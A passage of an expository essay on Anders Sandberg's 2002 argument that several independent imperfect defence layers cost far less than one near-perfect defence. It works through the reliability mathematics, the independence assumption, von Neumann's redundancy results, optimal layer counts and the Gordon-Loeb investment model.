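# Many imperfect defences or one near-perfect defence: the cost and reliability argument

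## Sandberg's 2002 argument and the terms it uses

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several barriers between a threat and what it could destroy, so that if one fails, another may still stop the threat. Examples include a moat in front of a castle wall and one network firewall behind another. The alternative is to spend the whole budget on making one barrier as close to perfect as possible. Choosing between them is a problem in decision theory and in reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates how often a system fails from how often its parts do. In August 2002 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the two options in a calculation of a few lines. On his figures, one near-perfect barrier costs a hundred million times as much as ten mediocre ones that are together just as reliable.

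Sandberg posted the calculation to the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute ran. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, describes the Extropians as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists, meaning people who want to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler belonged to the list, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, and several members later wrote at length about catastrophic risk.

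### The debate about perfect prevention

The discussion began on 16 August 2002, eleven months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Lee Corbin asked in *And What if Manhattan IS Nuked?* what the United States should do if terrorists destroyed Manhattan with a nuclear weapon. The early answers dealt with revenge and policing. Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice-president, wanted better language analysis, surveillance, profiling and covert killing. Sandberg found the list's foreign policy ideas poor and proposed a more abstract case, in which the attackers are a global ideological network whose members hold many citizenships and are hard to spot. Sandberg also asked when precautions against threats become threats themselves. Corbin's reply, which illustrated this worry, was to intern all suspects, even two or three percent of the population, and put up "telescreens everywhere",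 or else abandon the cities.

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence thought even this debate was too narrow, and offered a second scenario, set in 2011, in which a new pathogen appears in several major cities and kills most people within ten days. People outside the list had similar fears. On 21 August the physicist Richard Garwin (2002), in *Nuclear and Biological Megaterrorism*, ranked biological attack first and nuclear attack second among the terrorist threats the world should fear, and estimated that a smallpox attack with 100,000 initial infections might kill 30 million Americans in four months.

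Atkins concluded from the pathogen case that only a few things could "completely solve the problem": a totalitarian state that keeps dangerous technology in a few hands, a perfectly transparent society able to act almost instantly, or a superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind far more capable than any human. Once terrorists can design pathogens, Atkins argued, the defender must stop every attack before it starts, unless a cure is already at hand. Humanity can't be restored from a backup the way a computer user's files can be after a virus.

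Sandberg had already objected to the last item on that list. Extropians called a benevolent superintelligence that protects everyone a "Sysop", after the system operator of a computer network. The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Singularity Institute. By December 2001 he had given up on explaining it and insisted that it was one possible outcome of advanced AI and not part of the institute's programme. In August 2001 Atkins had asked what stable state could exist other than a Sysop or total death, and Sandberg had answered, "Stable states are dead states." On 17 August 2002 Sandberg put the objection in engineering terms, arguing that a Sysop's shield is a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system because it has no backup.

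In the same post, Sandberg stated the conclusion without the arithmetic, writing that it is better to have several imperfect layers of protection than to spend all effort on one "perfect" one. This was also roughly the position on AI that Sandberg had stated the year before at Extro 5, an Extropy Institute conference in San Jose. Sandberg's example of an imperfect layer was deterrence. A credible promise to destroy any attacker makes an attack less attractive to people who weigh the consequences. It does nothing against an irrational attacker, but it reduces one category of attacks and leaves resources for dealing with the others. Even the correspondent who had recommended the Sysop, writing as Avatar Polymorph, agreed the next day that layers and failsafes were "absolutely rational".

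### Schneier on how security fails

In support, Sandberg cited Charles C. Mann's *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a profile of the security expert Bruce Schneier in the September issue of *The Atlantic*. Schneier had made his name in cryptography but stopped believing it was a complete answer. Mann illustrates why with the case of an American gambling suspect who kept a crucial file under strong encryption. FBI agents did not have to break the encryption, because they installed a device on his computer that recorded the passphrase as he typed it.

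Schneier concluded that the most important thing about a security measure is how well it fails. In the engineering terms Mann borrows, a brittle measure protects fully until it breaks and then not at all, while a ductile one stretches and sags first. Mann encountered brittle security at Seattle's airport, where a concession worker ran through a metal detector and onto the subway between terminals. The authorities had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again, which delayed flights across the country. A button to stop the subway would have contained the mistake.

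Schneier favoured several modest measures for aircraft, including reinforced cockpit doors, passengers who fight back, armed guards on some flights and a rule that no bag flies without its owner. None is complete; the bag rule, for instance, does not stop a bomber who is willing to die with the bag. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, read these measures together as a multi-layer defence, which is how Sandberg had meant the article to be read.

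Schneier's case and Sandberg's only partly overlap. Mann's article contains no formula, and many of the measures Mann praises limit the damage after a barrier has failed, such as the subway button and the practice of keeping government records in many separate databases. Sandberg's calculation doesn't allow for partial damage, because each layer either stops the threat or lets all of it through. That describes cockpit doors and guards but not compartments, which may be worth as much.

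### The calculation

Sandberg (2002) replied to Atkins on 18 August in *Re: And What if Manhattan IS Nuked?*. The post starts with what Sandberg called a "super defense", here a single defence. This is one barrier, such as a force field or a superintelligence, built to be reliable enough to use without a backup. No barrier is perfect, so it fails against a given threat with some probability P greater than zero. Sandberg expected its cost to grow at least as fast as 1/P. At that rate, a defence that lets through one threat in a thousand costs at least ten times as much as one that lets through one in a hundred. A rule that gives the cost for each probability of failure is a cost function. Sandberg introduced this one with the words "I would expect" and gave no data or other support for it.

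The alternative to a single defence is a series of layers, each of which a threat must get past and each of which could stop the threat by itself. Q is the probability that a layer fails when a threat reaches it, and N is the number of layers. Sandberg's layers each stop 90% of threats, so Q is 0.1, and by the same cost function each layer costs 1/0.1, or 10. The units are arbitrary because only the comparison between the two designs matters.

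Suppose a thousand threats meet two layers of defence, and the first layer stops 900. If the second stops 90% of the remaining 100, ten get past both, so the pair fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The pair costs 20, while a single defence with the same failure rate costs 100.

Everything here hangs on the phrase "90% of those 100". A record of stopping 90% of all threats is not enough; the second layer has to stop 90% of the threats that have already beaten the first. The general rule for two events A and B, as the University of Toronto's lesson *Statistical Independence and Multiplication Rules* gives it, is

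P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B),

where P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. Two events are independent if knowing about one tells you nothing about the probability of the other. In that case P(A|B) is simply P(A), and the two plain probabilities multiply. But suppose that the second layer is blind to exactly the same threats as the first. Then all 100 get through, and the defender has paid 20 for what one layer gives for 10. Sandberg's post never uses the word "independence". The assumption comes in quietly, with the remark that a threat past the first layer still has a 1 − Q chance of being caught by the next.

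NIST's engineering handbook calls this arrangement the "parallel or redundant model". "Parallel" here means that the system survives as long as one part works, even though layers of defence usually stand one behind another. In a textbook exercise from Open Oregon, a patient is on a ventilator during a storm. The hospital's electricity fails with probability 0.4, and each of two backup generators fails with probability 0.15. All three fail together with probability 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.009, so the patient has power with probability 0.991. That answer is right if the storm that threatens the mains does not affect the generators.

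The probability that N equal and independent layers all fail is Q^N, and their total cost is N/Q. A single defence with the same probability of failure costs 1/Q^N. The following comparison is for layers that each stop 90% of threats.

| Layers | Probability that all fail | Cost of the layers | Cost of one equally reliable defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 100 |
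| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion (10^-10) | 100 | 10 billion (10^10) |

Sandberg's post gives the last row. Each further layer adds 10 to the cost of the layered defence and multiplies the cost of the single defence by ten. Since Sandberg said "at least as 1/P", the right-hand column is a minimum, and a steeper cost function would make the single defence even more expensive. Nobody could confirm the ten-layer figure by counting failures, because that would take tens of billions of attacks, so confidence in it has to rest on multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

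Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant on the list, replied that layering was already a "standard tenet of security design" which every certified professional learns, and that IBM's network designs call for two or more small firewalls in place of one very strong one. Newstrom's reason differs a little from Sandberg's. Newstrom argued that layers work because each one resists different unknown attacks. This is a claim about diversity, meaning that the layers rest on different principles and so are less likely to fail on the same threat. Sandberg takes the benefit of diversity for granted and adds a price comparison, which the standard tenet lacked.

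### Two remarks on perfection

Sandberg added two points against Atkins's demand for certainty. One is that perfection is physically impossible, because quantum tunnelling (the small chance that a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb) or a freak thermodynamic event could always let a threat through. This is literally true but hardly matters by itself, since a defence that only such accidents could defeat would satisfy anyone. It matters more when combined with the cost function, because 1/P grows without limit as P approaches zero, so exactly 100% safety would require infinite spending.

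A defence can also cost more than the disaster it prevents. The expected cost of a disaster is its probability multiplied by its damage. If a disaster would do damage worth 1,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, its expected cost is 10, and a defence priced at 20 is a bad purchase even if it works perfectly. This calculation is harder to apply to extinction, and Sandberg conceded to Atkins that humanity has no backup. Sandberg still holds that a protection that makes being human intolerable is not worth having, which counts against both the totalitarian state and Corbin's telescreens. This view is a value judgement that no calculation in the post supports, and a reader who prefers any human future to none will reject it. The same objection applies to layered defences, since ten cheap layers of surveillance could be just as hard to live under as one expensive one.

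### The four premises

The arithmetic is sound, but whether it describes real defences depends on four premises. Any one of them could be false while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

1. *Defences can be counted as layers.* There has to be a fact about whether a system is one barrier or ten, and a threat must have to pass every layer, with no way round. Yudkowsky called the argument "rather specious" on this ground, and Sandberg answered that it holds for all forms of defence, a superintelligence's included.
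2. *Cost rises at least as 1/P.* The same rule has to price both the single defence and each layer, and ten layers must cost no more together than the sum of their separate prices.
3. *Failures are independent.* No common cause, meaning a single event or flaw that disables several layers at once, may be at work.
4. *The defender knows Q, and Q holds for the threats that will come.* A rate measured on past threats has to carry over to novel threats, which nobody had in mind when designing the layers, and to opponents who study the defence before they attack. Atkins pressed the first half of this, demanding defences that anticipate everything in advance.

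An error in the second premise changes how much the defence costs, while errors in the third or fourth change how safe it is and compound from layer to layer. If each of the ten layers lets through 30% of threats when its designers believed 10%, the whole defence fails about six times in a million, nearly 60,000 times as often as planned.

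## What counts as one defence and what counts as many

Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Sandberg's calculation rests on a choice of labels. He said Sandberg calls a shield with several components multi-layer when humans propose it, but counts a superintelligence's design as a single layer, however intricate it is inside. Yudkowsky thought the only reason for the difference was that humans can't follow the superintelligence's design and so see it as one thing. He argued that the best design might not divide into "chunky discrete" layers. He added that the human system covers far less and that all of it sits in one small "human basket".

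Sandberg replied that a superintelligence would use layers too, whether or not humans could understand them, because the argument for layers applies to every form of defence. He added that the question was how to protect people well enough to reach the era of superintelligence safely, rather than what a hypothetical superintelligence could do, and that this required systems humans can build, maintain and upgrade.

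Sandberg concedes more in the first half of this answer than he seems to have noticed. The original post calculated the cost of a superintelligence as a single defence. If a superintelligence would layer its shield, the cost of layered defences applies to that shield too, and the cost comparison no longer counts against it. Yudkowsky is right about that much, but his reply doesn't address the arithmetic or Sandberg's complaint from the day before that there is no backup if a Sysop fails.

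The second half is about the designs available now rather than the best design. It holds whatever a layer turns out to be, but it doesn't show that adequate human defences exist. Atkins asked that evening what the layers would consist of against a suitcase nuclear bomb or a designed pathogen. He pointed out that governments and companies had not yet perfected a layered defence against passenger jets, a forty-year-old technology.

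### A test for layers

The number of layers can't be used in a formula if it depends on how well the observer understands the design. A workable rule is to count two barriers as separate layers against a given threat if each could stop that threat alone and each can fail while the other holds.

Chemical engineers, who must count layers to judge whether a plant is safe enough, use a stricter rule. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), covers any device, system or action that can prevent the accident, provided that neither the triggering event nor any other layer impairs it. AIChE's *LOPA*, on layer of protection analysis, adds that the safeguard must be auditable. Under the two-part rule, barriers that sometimes fail together still count as two, although Q^N then makes them look safer than they are. That rule still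 seems better, since hardly any pair of real barriers is completely independent.

The number of layers in a defence depends on the attack as well as on the defence itself. If a door has two locks that open with the same key, a burglar who picks locks faces two layers, because picking one leaves the other shut, but a burglar who has stolen the key faces only one.

It is harder to say whether doubling a wall's thickness adds a layer. If a cannonball can go through 60 centimetres of stone, a 100-centimetre wall stops it but neither 50-centimetre half would do so alone, so the wall is one layer. Lead shielding against gamma rays is different. If one slab lets through half the rays, ten slabs let through one in 1,024, whether they stand apart or form one block. Each slab can absorb a ray that the slabs in front missed, so the block counts as ten layers. It also has the cost advantage of layering,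 since it costs only about ten times as much as one slab but lets through 1/512 as much radiation. Newstrom had told the list that diversity makes a paper towel of several cheap plies stronger than one tough ply, but plies of the same paper are not diverse. If they are stronger, it is for some other reason, such as a tear stopping at the gap between them.

With a vault and an alarm, the rule gives no clear answer. The alarm can stop a burglar only by bringing the police, and only if the vault holds until they arrive. If the police take ten minutes and the burglar needs two to open the vault, the vault's failure has caused the alarm's failure. If the burglar needs an hour, the police can catch someone who would have beaten the vault, and the pair looks like two layers. The burglar's time and the police's time matter more than whether we count one layer or two. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*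 (OscarD, 2025) lists this kind of help between layers among the reasons for building them, giving the example of a defensive outpost that can't stop an invading army but may still delay it and send back information.

Three pumps on one power supply pass both parts of the rule if one pump is enough to keep the water out, because each can break down while the others run. If each breaks down independently 10% of the time, all three are down together 0.1% of the time. But if the supply also fails 1% of the time, the chance of a flood is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, and a fourth pump lowers it only to 1.01%. Counting only the pumps would put the chance at 0.1%, so the calculation has to include the supply as a separate part with no backup. OscarD makes the same point about a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all draw on one supply.

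### Spares, partial barriers and other threats

A spare part, though easily mistaken for a layer, only makes an existing layer more reliable. It lowers Q without adding to N. Suppose a ship's pump clears ten tonnes of water an hour and an identical pump is in the store. The spare helps if the first pump burns out, but not if twelve tonnes an hour come in and the crew can run only one pump at a time, because even a working pump can't keep up with that leak. The hospital's backup generators are different only because the threat there is the loss of power, which either generator can restore.

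Some barriers fail the first part of the rule. Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's post, remarked that nobody can put a line of six children in front of a tank and call it defence in depth. Each child fails to stop the tank with probability 1, so all six fail with probability 1^6 = 1. Six barriers that each stop 5% of tanks would be real layers, though poor ones, and would together let through 74%. Other barriers have no effect alone but a large one together, like two people holding shut a door that neither could hold alone. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give a failure probability of 1, which overstates the risk, so it makes sense to count the two people as one layer.

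The most common mistake may be to count defences against different threats as layers against the same one. In OscarD's pandemic example, screening orders to laboratories that make DNA can catch a person who is assembling a pathogen, and watching for animal diseases that jump to humans can catch a natural outbreak. A country with both has one layer against each threat. If each fails 10% of the time, the chance of missing a given threat is 10%, but a planner who multiplies the two would put it at 1%. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that the same safeguard may qualify as a layer for one hazard and not for another, and that errors in deciding this are common. N therefore depends on the threat as well as the defence, and a defence that faces five kinds of threat may have five different values of N.

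### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Yudkowsky's intricate shield that looks like a single thing has a close counterpart in the theory of computing. In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the California Institute of Technology on building dependable machines from parts that sometimes make errors. His lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), appeared in a book in 1956. In his model, each part gives a wrong output with a small probability ε, whatever the other parts do. If the machine's answer comes from a single final part, the machine can't be more reliable than that part.

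One remedy is to run three copies of the machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so copies that err 10% of the time give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can err too. If it errs in 1% of votes, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the problem of who will watch the watchman. Taking votes on the votes keeps errors under control, but it roughly triples the number of parts with every step of the calculation. Von Neumann calculated that 160 steps would require 2 × 10^76 parts.

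His better scheme, multiplexing, does away with the last part by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and each component with a network of components. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between is a malfunction. After every operation, further components combine the wires in small groups and push the bundle back towards all on or all off, so a few faulty parts cannot spoil the answer.

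With components that err once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires uses thousands of components and malfunctions just under 3% of the time, which is worse than a single component. A bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions about 3 times in 10 billion. Shannon wrote that replacing one component with 60,000 reduces the error rate from 1 in 200 to 10^-20, though von Neumann's formula gives a figure nearer 10^-18. Even with the weaker figure, a cost proportional to 1/P would rise by a factor of 5 × 10^15, while the number of components rises by a factor of 60,000. So a near-perfect device can be far cheaper than Sandberg's cost function allows if its builder makes it from many imperfect ones.

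In von Neumann's multiplexing design, if components err more than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle, however large, gets the risk of malfunction below a fixed floor. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) restates the general position that reliable computation is possible only below some such threshold and needs redundancy that grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives the same logarithmic growth and states the other assumption, that the gates malfunction independently.

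Von Neumann's design shuffles the wires between stages to get that independence. Wires that branch from the same source always agree, so a vote among them can't correct an error. He also called the assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, since a real component's rate may change with its inputs, its history and its surroundings.

### A circuit of four relays

In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956), Edward Moore and Claude Shannon obtained a stronger result for a simpler part, the relay, which is a switch that an electric signal closes. They proved that enough relays in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are.

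A relay can fail in two ways: it can stay open when it should close, or be closed when it should be open. Suppose each happens 10% of the time. Two relays in parallel pass current if either closes, so they fail to connect 1% of the time but connect wrongly 19% of the time. For two relays in series, these rates are reversed.

Four relays can reduce both errors. Put two in series on one path and two in series on a second path, parallel to the first. Drăgoi and Beiu (2019), in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*, give the two rules needed. If each relay is closed with probability p, two in series connect with probability p², and two in parallel with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The whole circuit therefore connects with probability

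1 − (1 − p²)².

When the relays should be closed, p is 0.9 and the circuit connects with probability 0.964. When they should be open, p is 0.1 and it connects with probability 0.020. A builder can then replace each relay with a copy of the whole circuit, and repeat.

| Relays | Fails to connect when it should | Connects when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.50% | 0.079% |
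| 64 | 0.010% | 0.00013% |

This arrangement helps only if a relay closes more than about 62% of the time when it should and less often than that when it shouldn't. Relays that don't meet this condition need a different arrangement. The paths join directly, so there is no voter at the end to limit the result, though the calculation assumes the wires and the two terminals are perfect.

Extra parts can also make a system less reliable. Stephenson (1963), in a thesis at the US Air Force's engineering school, calculated that the best network for components that stick closed 10% of the time and stick open 0.04% of the time has two parallel paths of four components each. It fails about once in 5,000. By the same formula, a third path would raise the failure rate to about once in 3,300, because it adds another way to connect wrongly and helps little when two paths already hardly ever fail to connect.

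Layers of defence act on a threat as relays in series act on a current, and both can also block what they should let through. If ten checkpoints each wrongly turn back 10% of innocent travellers, only 35% of those travellers get through all ten. Sandberg's price of N/Q doesn't include this kind of error.

Given these results, it is more useful to compare designs by whether their parts can fail separately or all depend on something that has no backup than by whether they count as one defence or many. A 64-relay switch is one switch to its user, yet it survives the failure of any single relay, while a door with ten locks can depend on one key. Sandberg's phrase "single point of failure" describes this difference better than a count of layers does. However many barriers a Sysop maintains, one mind directs them all, and if its goals are wrong they may all fail together. Many people direct human-built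 defences, but people who learned from the same textbooks can make the same mistakes. Sandberg did not reply to that part of Yudkowsky's charge, the "human basket".

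## How many layers to build and how strong to make each

Sandberg chose ten layers as an illustration and didn't ask whether a different number would be cheaper. Engineers had been studying that kind of question for decades. In *Determining Component Reliability and Redundancy for Optimum System Reliability*, Tillman, Hwang and Kuo (1977) examined how best to balance adding components to a system against improving each one, within limits on cost, weight and volume. If all four of Sandberg's premises hold, his version of the problem can be solved exactly. The cheapest design has more than twice as many layers as his, and each layer fails more than a third of the time.

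### The cheapest number of layers

Suppose the defender wants the whole defence to fail with probability P and builds it from N equal, independent layers. Since Q^N has to equal P, each layer must fail with probability P^(1/N). At Sandberg's price of 1/Q a layer then costs P^(-1/N), and all of them together cost

N × P^(-1/N).

For a target of one failure in 10 billion, which is what Sandberg's ten layers achieve, the totals are as follows.

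| Layers | How often each layer fails | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 1% | 500 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 23 | 37% | 62.6 |
| 50 | 63% | 79.2 |
| 100 | 79% | 126 |

Adding a second layer cuts the total cost by 99.998%. The total starts to rise again after about 23 layers, because under this rule even a layer that stops nothing (Q = 1) costs 1.

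To find the minimum for any target, take the logarithm of the total cost, which is ln N + ln(1/P)/N. Its derivative, 1/N − ln(1/P)/N², is zero when

N = ln(1/P).

For a target failure probability P of one in 10 billion, the cheapest number of layers is ln(1/P), or 23.03. Each layer then fails with probability 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the target. The total cost is e × ln(1/P), so making the whole defence ten times safer takes 2.3 more layers and adds 6.26 to the cost. The same improvement multiplies the cost of a single defence by ten.

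Any number of layers from 16 to 35 costs within 8% of the minimum, but Sandberg's ten cost about 60% more than necessary. A defender with modest aims should build only one layer, because two are cheaper than one only if P has to be below 25%.

All this assumes that the layers are equally reliable. *Reliability allocation through cost minimization* proves that, under the usual conditions on cost functions, the redundant components in the cheapest design have identical reliability, so the assumption does not exclude that design.

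### The price of a useless layer

The 37% figure depends on a layer that does nothing having a price of 1, which Sandberg probably didn't intend. If the price is 1/Q − 1 instead, a useless layer is free and there is no optimum, because using more, weaker layers always lowers the total cost for the same overall protection. The total is 39.6 for 23 layers, 25.9 for 100 and 23.3 for 1,000, and it keeps falling towards ln(1/P), or 23.03. With 1,000 layers, each one stops only about 2.3% of the threats that reach it.

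Even a weak layer needs space, staff and upkeep. Suppose these add a fixed cost of 10 per layer, so that each layer costs 1/Q + 10. Ten layers then cost 200, eleven cost 199 and twelve cost 202. With eleven, the cheapest option, each layer fails about 12% of the time, which is close to what Sandberg proposed. If the fixed cost is 100, the cheapest design has six layers.

Engineers who optimise redundant systems often add a surcharge that grows with the number of components. The formula in *Novel General Active Reliability Redundancy Allocation Problems and Algorithm* (2021) multiplies the price of one component by n + exp(n/4), where n is the number of components and exp(n/4) is the surcharge. With ten components, exp(n/4) is 12.2, so the surcharge exceeds the price of the components themselves. If each layer is priced at Sandberg's 1/Q, this formula also makes eleven layers the cheapest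 design, at about 216.

The best number of layers can be 6, 11, 23 or as many as possible, depending on the fixed charge per layer, which Sandberg does not mention in his post. His main conclusion is much less sensitive to this charge. Two layers remain cheaper than one until the charge reaches almost 10 billion, which is nearly the price of the single defence.

### A general test

The test becomes simple on a scale where the strengths of layers add up. Let the strength of a barrier be x = ln(1/Q). A barrier that stops 90% of threats has strength 2.3, and one that stops 99% has strength 4.6. Independent failure probabilities multiply, so strengths add, and a defence with target P needs a total strength of X = ln(1/P). Write g(x) for the price of a barrier of strength x. The defender can then buy X in one piece or in several, and the shape of g decides which is cheaper:

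- If g is convex and g(0) = 0, layering never costs more than a single defence.
- If g is concave and g(0) is at least 0, a single defence never costs more than layering.
- If g(x) is proportional to x, the two cost the same.

A convex curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. When g(0) = 0, the line from the origin to (X, g(X)) has height g(X)/N at X/N, so g(X/N) ≤ g(X)/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives N × g(X/N) ≤ g(X), which means that N equal layers cost no more than one defence.

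A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. A design divides the total strength X among layers of strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, which need not be equal. If g(0) is at least 0, the line from (0, g(0)) to (X, g(X)) has a height of at least (xᵢ/X) × g(X) at each xᵢ. Each layer therefore costs at least that much. The fractions xᵢ/X add up to 1, so the layers together cost at least g(X), the cost of a single layer of strength X. If cost is proportional to strength, so that g(x) = cx, every design costs cX.

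When the price is convex, each extra unit of strength in the same barrier costs more than the last, so it is cheaper to stop improving that barrier and start another, where the first units cost less. When the price is concave, each extra unit costs less than the last, so a defender who starts another barrier loses the lower cost of later units. The defender also pays a fixed cost, g(0), for every layer.

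Sandberg's cost per layer, 1/Q, is e^x on this scale. It is convex, but even a layer of zero strength costs 1, so it doesn't quite meet the first condition. This fixed cost is why too many layers can cost too much. In mixed cases like this, the defender should build layers of about the strength that minimises g(x)/x, the cost per unit of strength. For e^x that strength is x = 1, which again gives Q = 1/e.

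Sandberg's assumption that the price rises "at least as 1/P" is also stronger than the argument needs. If the price rose only with the cube root of 1/P, a single defence with one failure in 10 billion would cost 2,154, while eight layers would provide the same reliability for 21. Any positive power of 1/P is convex in x, so layering is cheaper under all of them once the target is strict enough.

The price of the lead shielding in the earlier example is proportional to its thickness, so ten separate slabs cost the same as one block of the same total thickness. If each slab also needs its own frame, the slabs cost more with no compensating advantage, and the single block is the better choice. Von Neumann's multiplexed machines are also close to proportional, since their size grows roughly with ln(1/P), so a builder would gain little by stacking several of them.

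The price could be concave where a large initial outlay buys most of the protection and further safety costs little. When a village moves off a flood plain, for example, most of the expense is in the move itself, and a site twenty metres above the river may cost no more than one at ten. Sandberg and Atkins may disagree partly because they assume different shapes for g. Atkins hoped for a superintelligence that would solve the whole problem once it existed, which suggests a huge initial cost and a low cost for further strength. Sandberg priced the same machine at 1/P, which is convex. Neither gave evidence for his curve, and the right one can't be determined from the arithmetic of layers.

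### A buyer who can choose how safe to be

Sandberg compares what each design costs when the probability of disaster, P, is fixed at one in 10 billion. This is unfair to the single defence, because nobody has to buy that much safety at that price. A sensible buyer minimises the price of the defence plus the expected loss, which is P multiplied by the cost of the disaster, D.

Suppose one threat is certain to come and the disaster would cost D = 10 billion in the same units. A single defence that fails with probability P costs 1/P, so the total of its cost and the expected loss is 1/P + D × P. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at P = 1/√D, or one in 100,000. The defence and the expected loss are then 100,000 each, for a total of 200,000. Paying 10 billion to bring P down to one in 10 billion would be absurd, because the defence would cost as much as the disaster. That level of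 protection minimises the total only if the disaster costs 10^20.

For N layers the total is N/Q + D × Q^N. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives Q^(N+1) = 1/D, and the total becomes

(N + 1) × D^(1/(N+1)).

This is the earlier formula for the cost of layers, with N + 1 in place of N and 1/D in place of P. The expected loss adds the same amount to the total as one more layer would. The earlier table therefore also gives this buyer's totals, shifted by one layer. Its entry for two layers is the total for a single defence, and its entry for 23 layers is the total for 22. With 22 layers, the buyer spends 59.9 on the defence and has an expected loss of 2.7, for a total of 62.6.

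The advantage of layering grows with the stakes.

| Cost of the disaster | Total with the best single defence | Total with the best layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12.6 (4 layers) | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 37.6 (13 layers) | 53 |
| 10 billion | 200,000 | 62.6 (22 layers) | 3,200 |

In the last row, layering is 3,200 times cheaper when the buyer can choose P. With P fixed at one in 10 billion, the best layered design was 160 million times cheaper. The 3,200 figure doesn't account for safety, since the buyer of the single defence accepts a risk about 37,000 times higher. Against a disaster that costs 100, layering saves less than half the money, and a small entry fee could cancel the saving.

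### When the loss has no upper limit

Nobody knows D for human extinction, and some people would refuse to give it any finite value. As long as D is finite, an error in estimating it has little effect on the total for a layered defence. That total is about e × ln D, so raising D by a factor of a million adds only about 38. The same change multiplies the total for a single defence by a thousand.

If D is infinite, every defence with P above zero leaves an infinite expected loss, so a P of one in ten comes out as bad as one in 10 billion. The formula then gives no basis for choosing between layers, a single defence and no defence. Atkins's demand to stop attacks "absolutely 100%" fits this case.

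One way to avoid putting a value on the loss, D, is to fix the budget and minimise the probability of failure, P. With a budget of 100, a single defence fails 1% of the time, Sandberg's ten layers fail once in 10 billion, and 37 layers fail about once in 10^16. Layering is therefore better even for someone who holds that extinction is infinitely bad. This method doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Sandberg's remark that a defence can cost more than the disaster it prevents makes sense only if the loss is finite, as does his rejection of protections that make life intolerable.

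### How much of the expected loss to spend

Economists of computer security have a standard model for the size of the budget, which Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, the same year as Sandberg's post. As Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it, an attack breaks into a system with probability v, and spending an amount z lowers that probability. Gordon and Loeb considered two formulas for the lower probability:

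v/(az + 1)^b and v^(az + 1),

where a and b measure how much protection the money buys. If b is 1, the first formula describes a single defence whose price rises in proportion to 1/P, apart from a constant. The second describes a stack of identical layers that each fail with probability v. There are az + 1 of them, and each new one costs 1/a.

Under both formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss without the investment. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that this limit holds whenever the probability of a breach is log-convex in spending, meaning that its logarithm is a convex function of the amount spent. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov with an independent proof. Log-convexity is equivalent to the condition that g is convex, because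 if each unit of money buys less extra strength than the last, each extra unit of strength costs more than the last.

To prove this, let r be the best level of spending divided by the expected loss that remains after it. At that level, one more unit of money reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit. By log-convexity, every earlier unit reduced the loss by at least as large a proportion. The original loss was therefore at least e^r times the remaining loss, so the best level of spending is at most r × e^(-r) times the original loss, and r × e^(-r) is never larger than 1/e.

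Lelarge also gives a reason to expect the condition to hold. A buyer chooses from a list of independent protections, each with a price and a factor by which it reduces the chance of a breach. The buyer first picks the ones that give the most strength for the money, so each later purchase gives less strength for the money than the one before. Strictly, this requires that buyers can purchase a fraction of a protection. If they can only buy whole protections, the curve has steps and the proof applies only approximately.

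The limit may not hold when the condition fails. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case in which the best investment is as much as 50% of the loss. The best investment is also half the loss when the breach probability is (1 − z/D)² for a loss of D. Spending D would make the system perfectly safe, but it is better to spend half of D and accept a 25% chance of a breach. The cost is a concave function of strength, so the buyer should put all the money into one defence.

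### Number against quality

The closest counterpart to Sandberg's calculation is *Defense in Depth* (2019) by Andrew Lohn, then at the RAND Corporation. Lohn draws two curves on a chart of the number of defences against their hardness, the probability that a defence holds. One curve joins all combinations that are equally safe, and the other joins all combinations that cost the same. The best design is where the two curves just touch, because a smaller budget could not reach the required safety.

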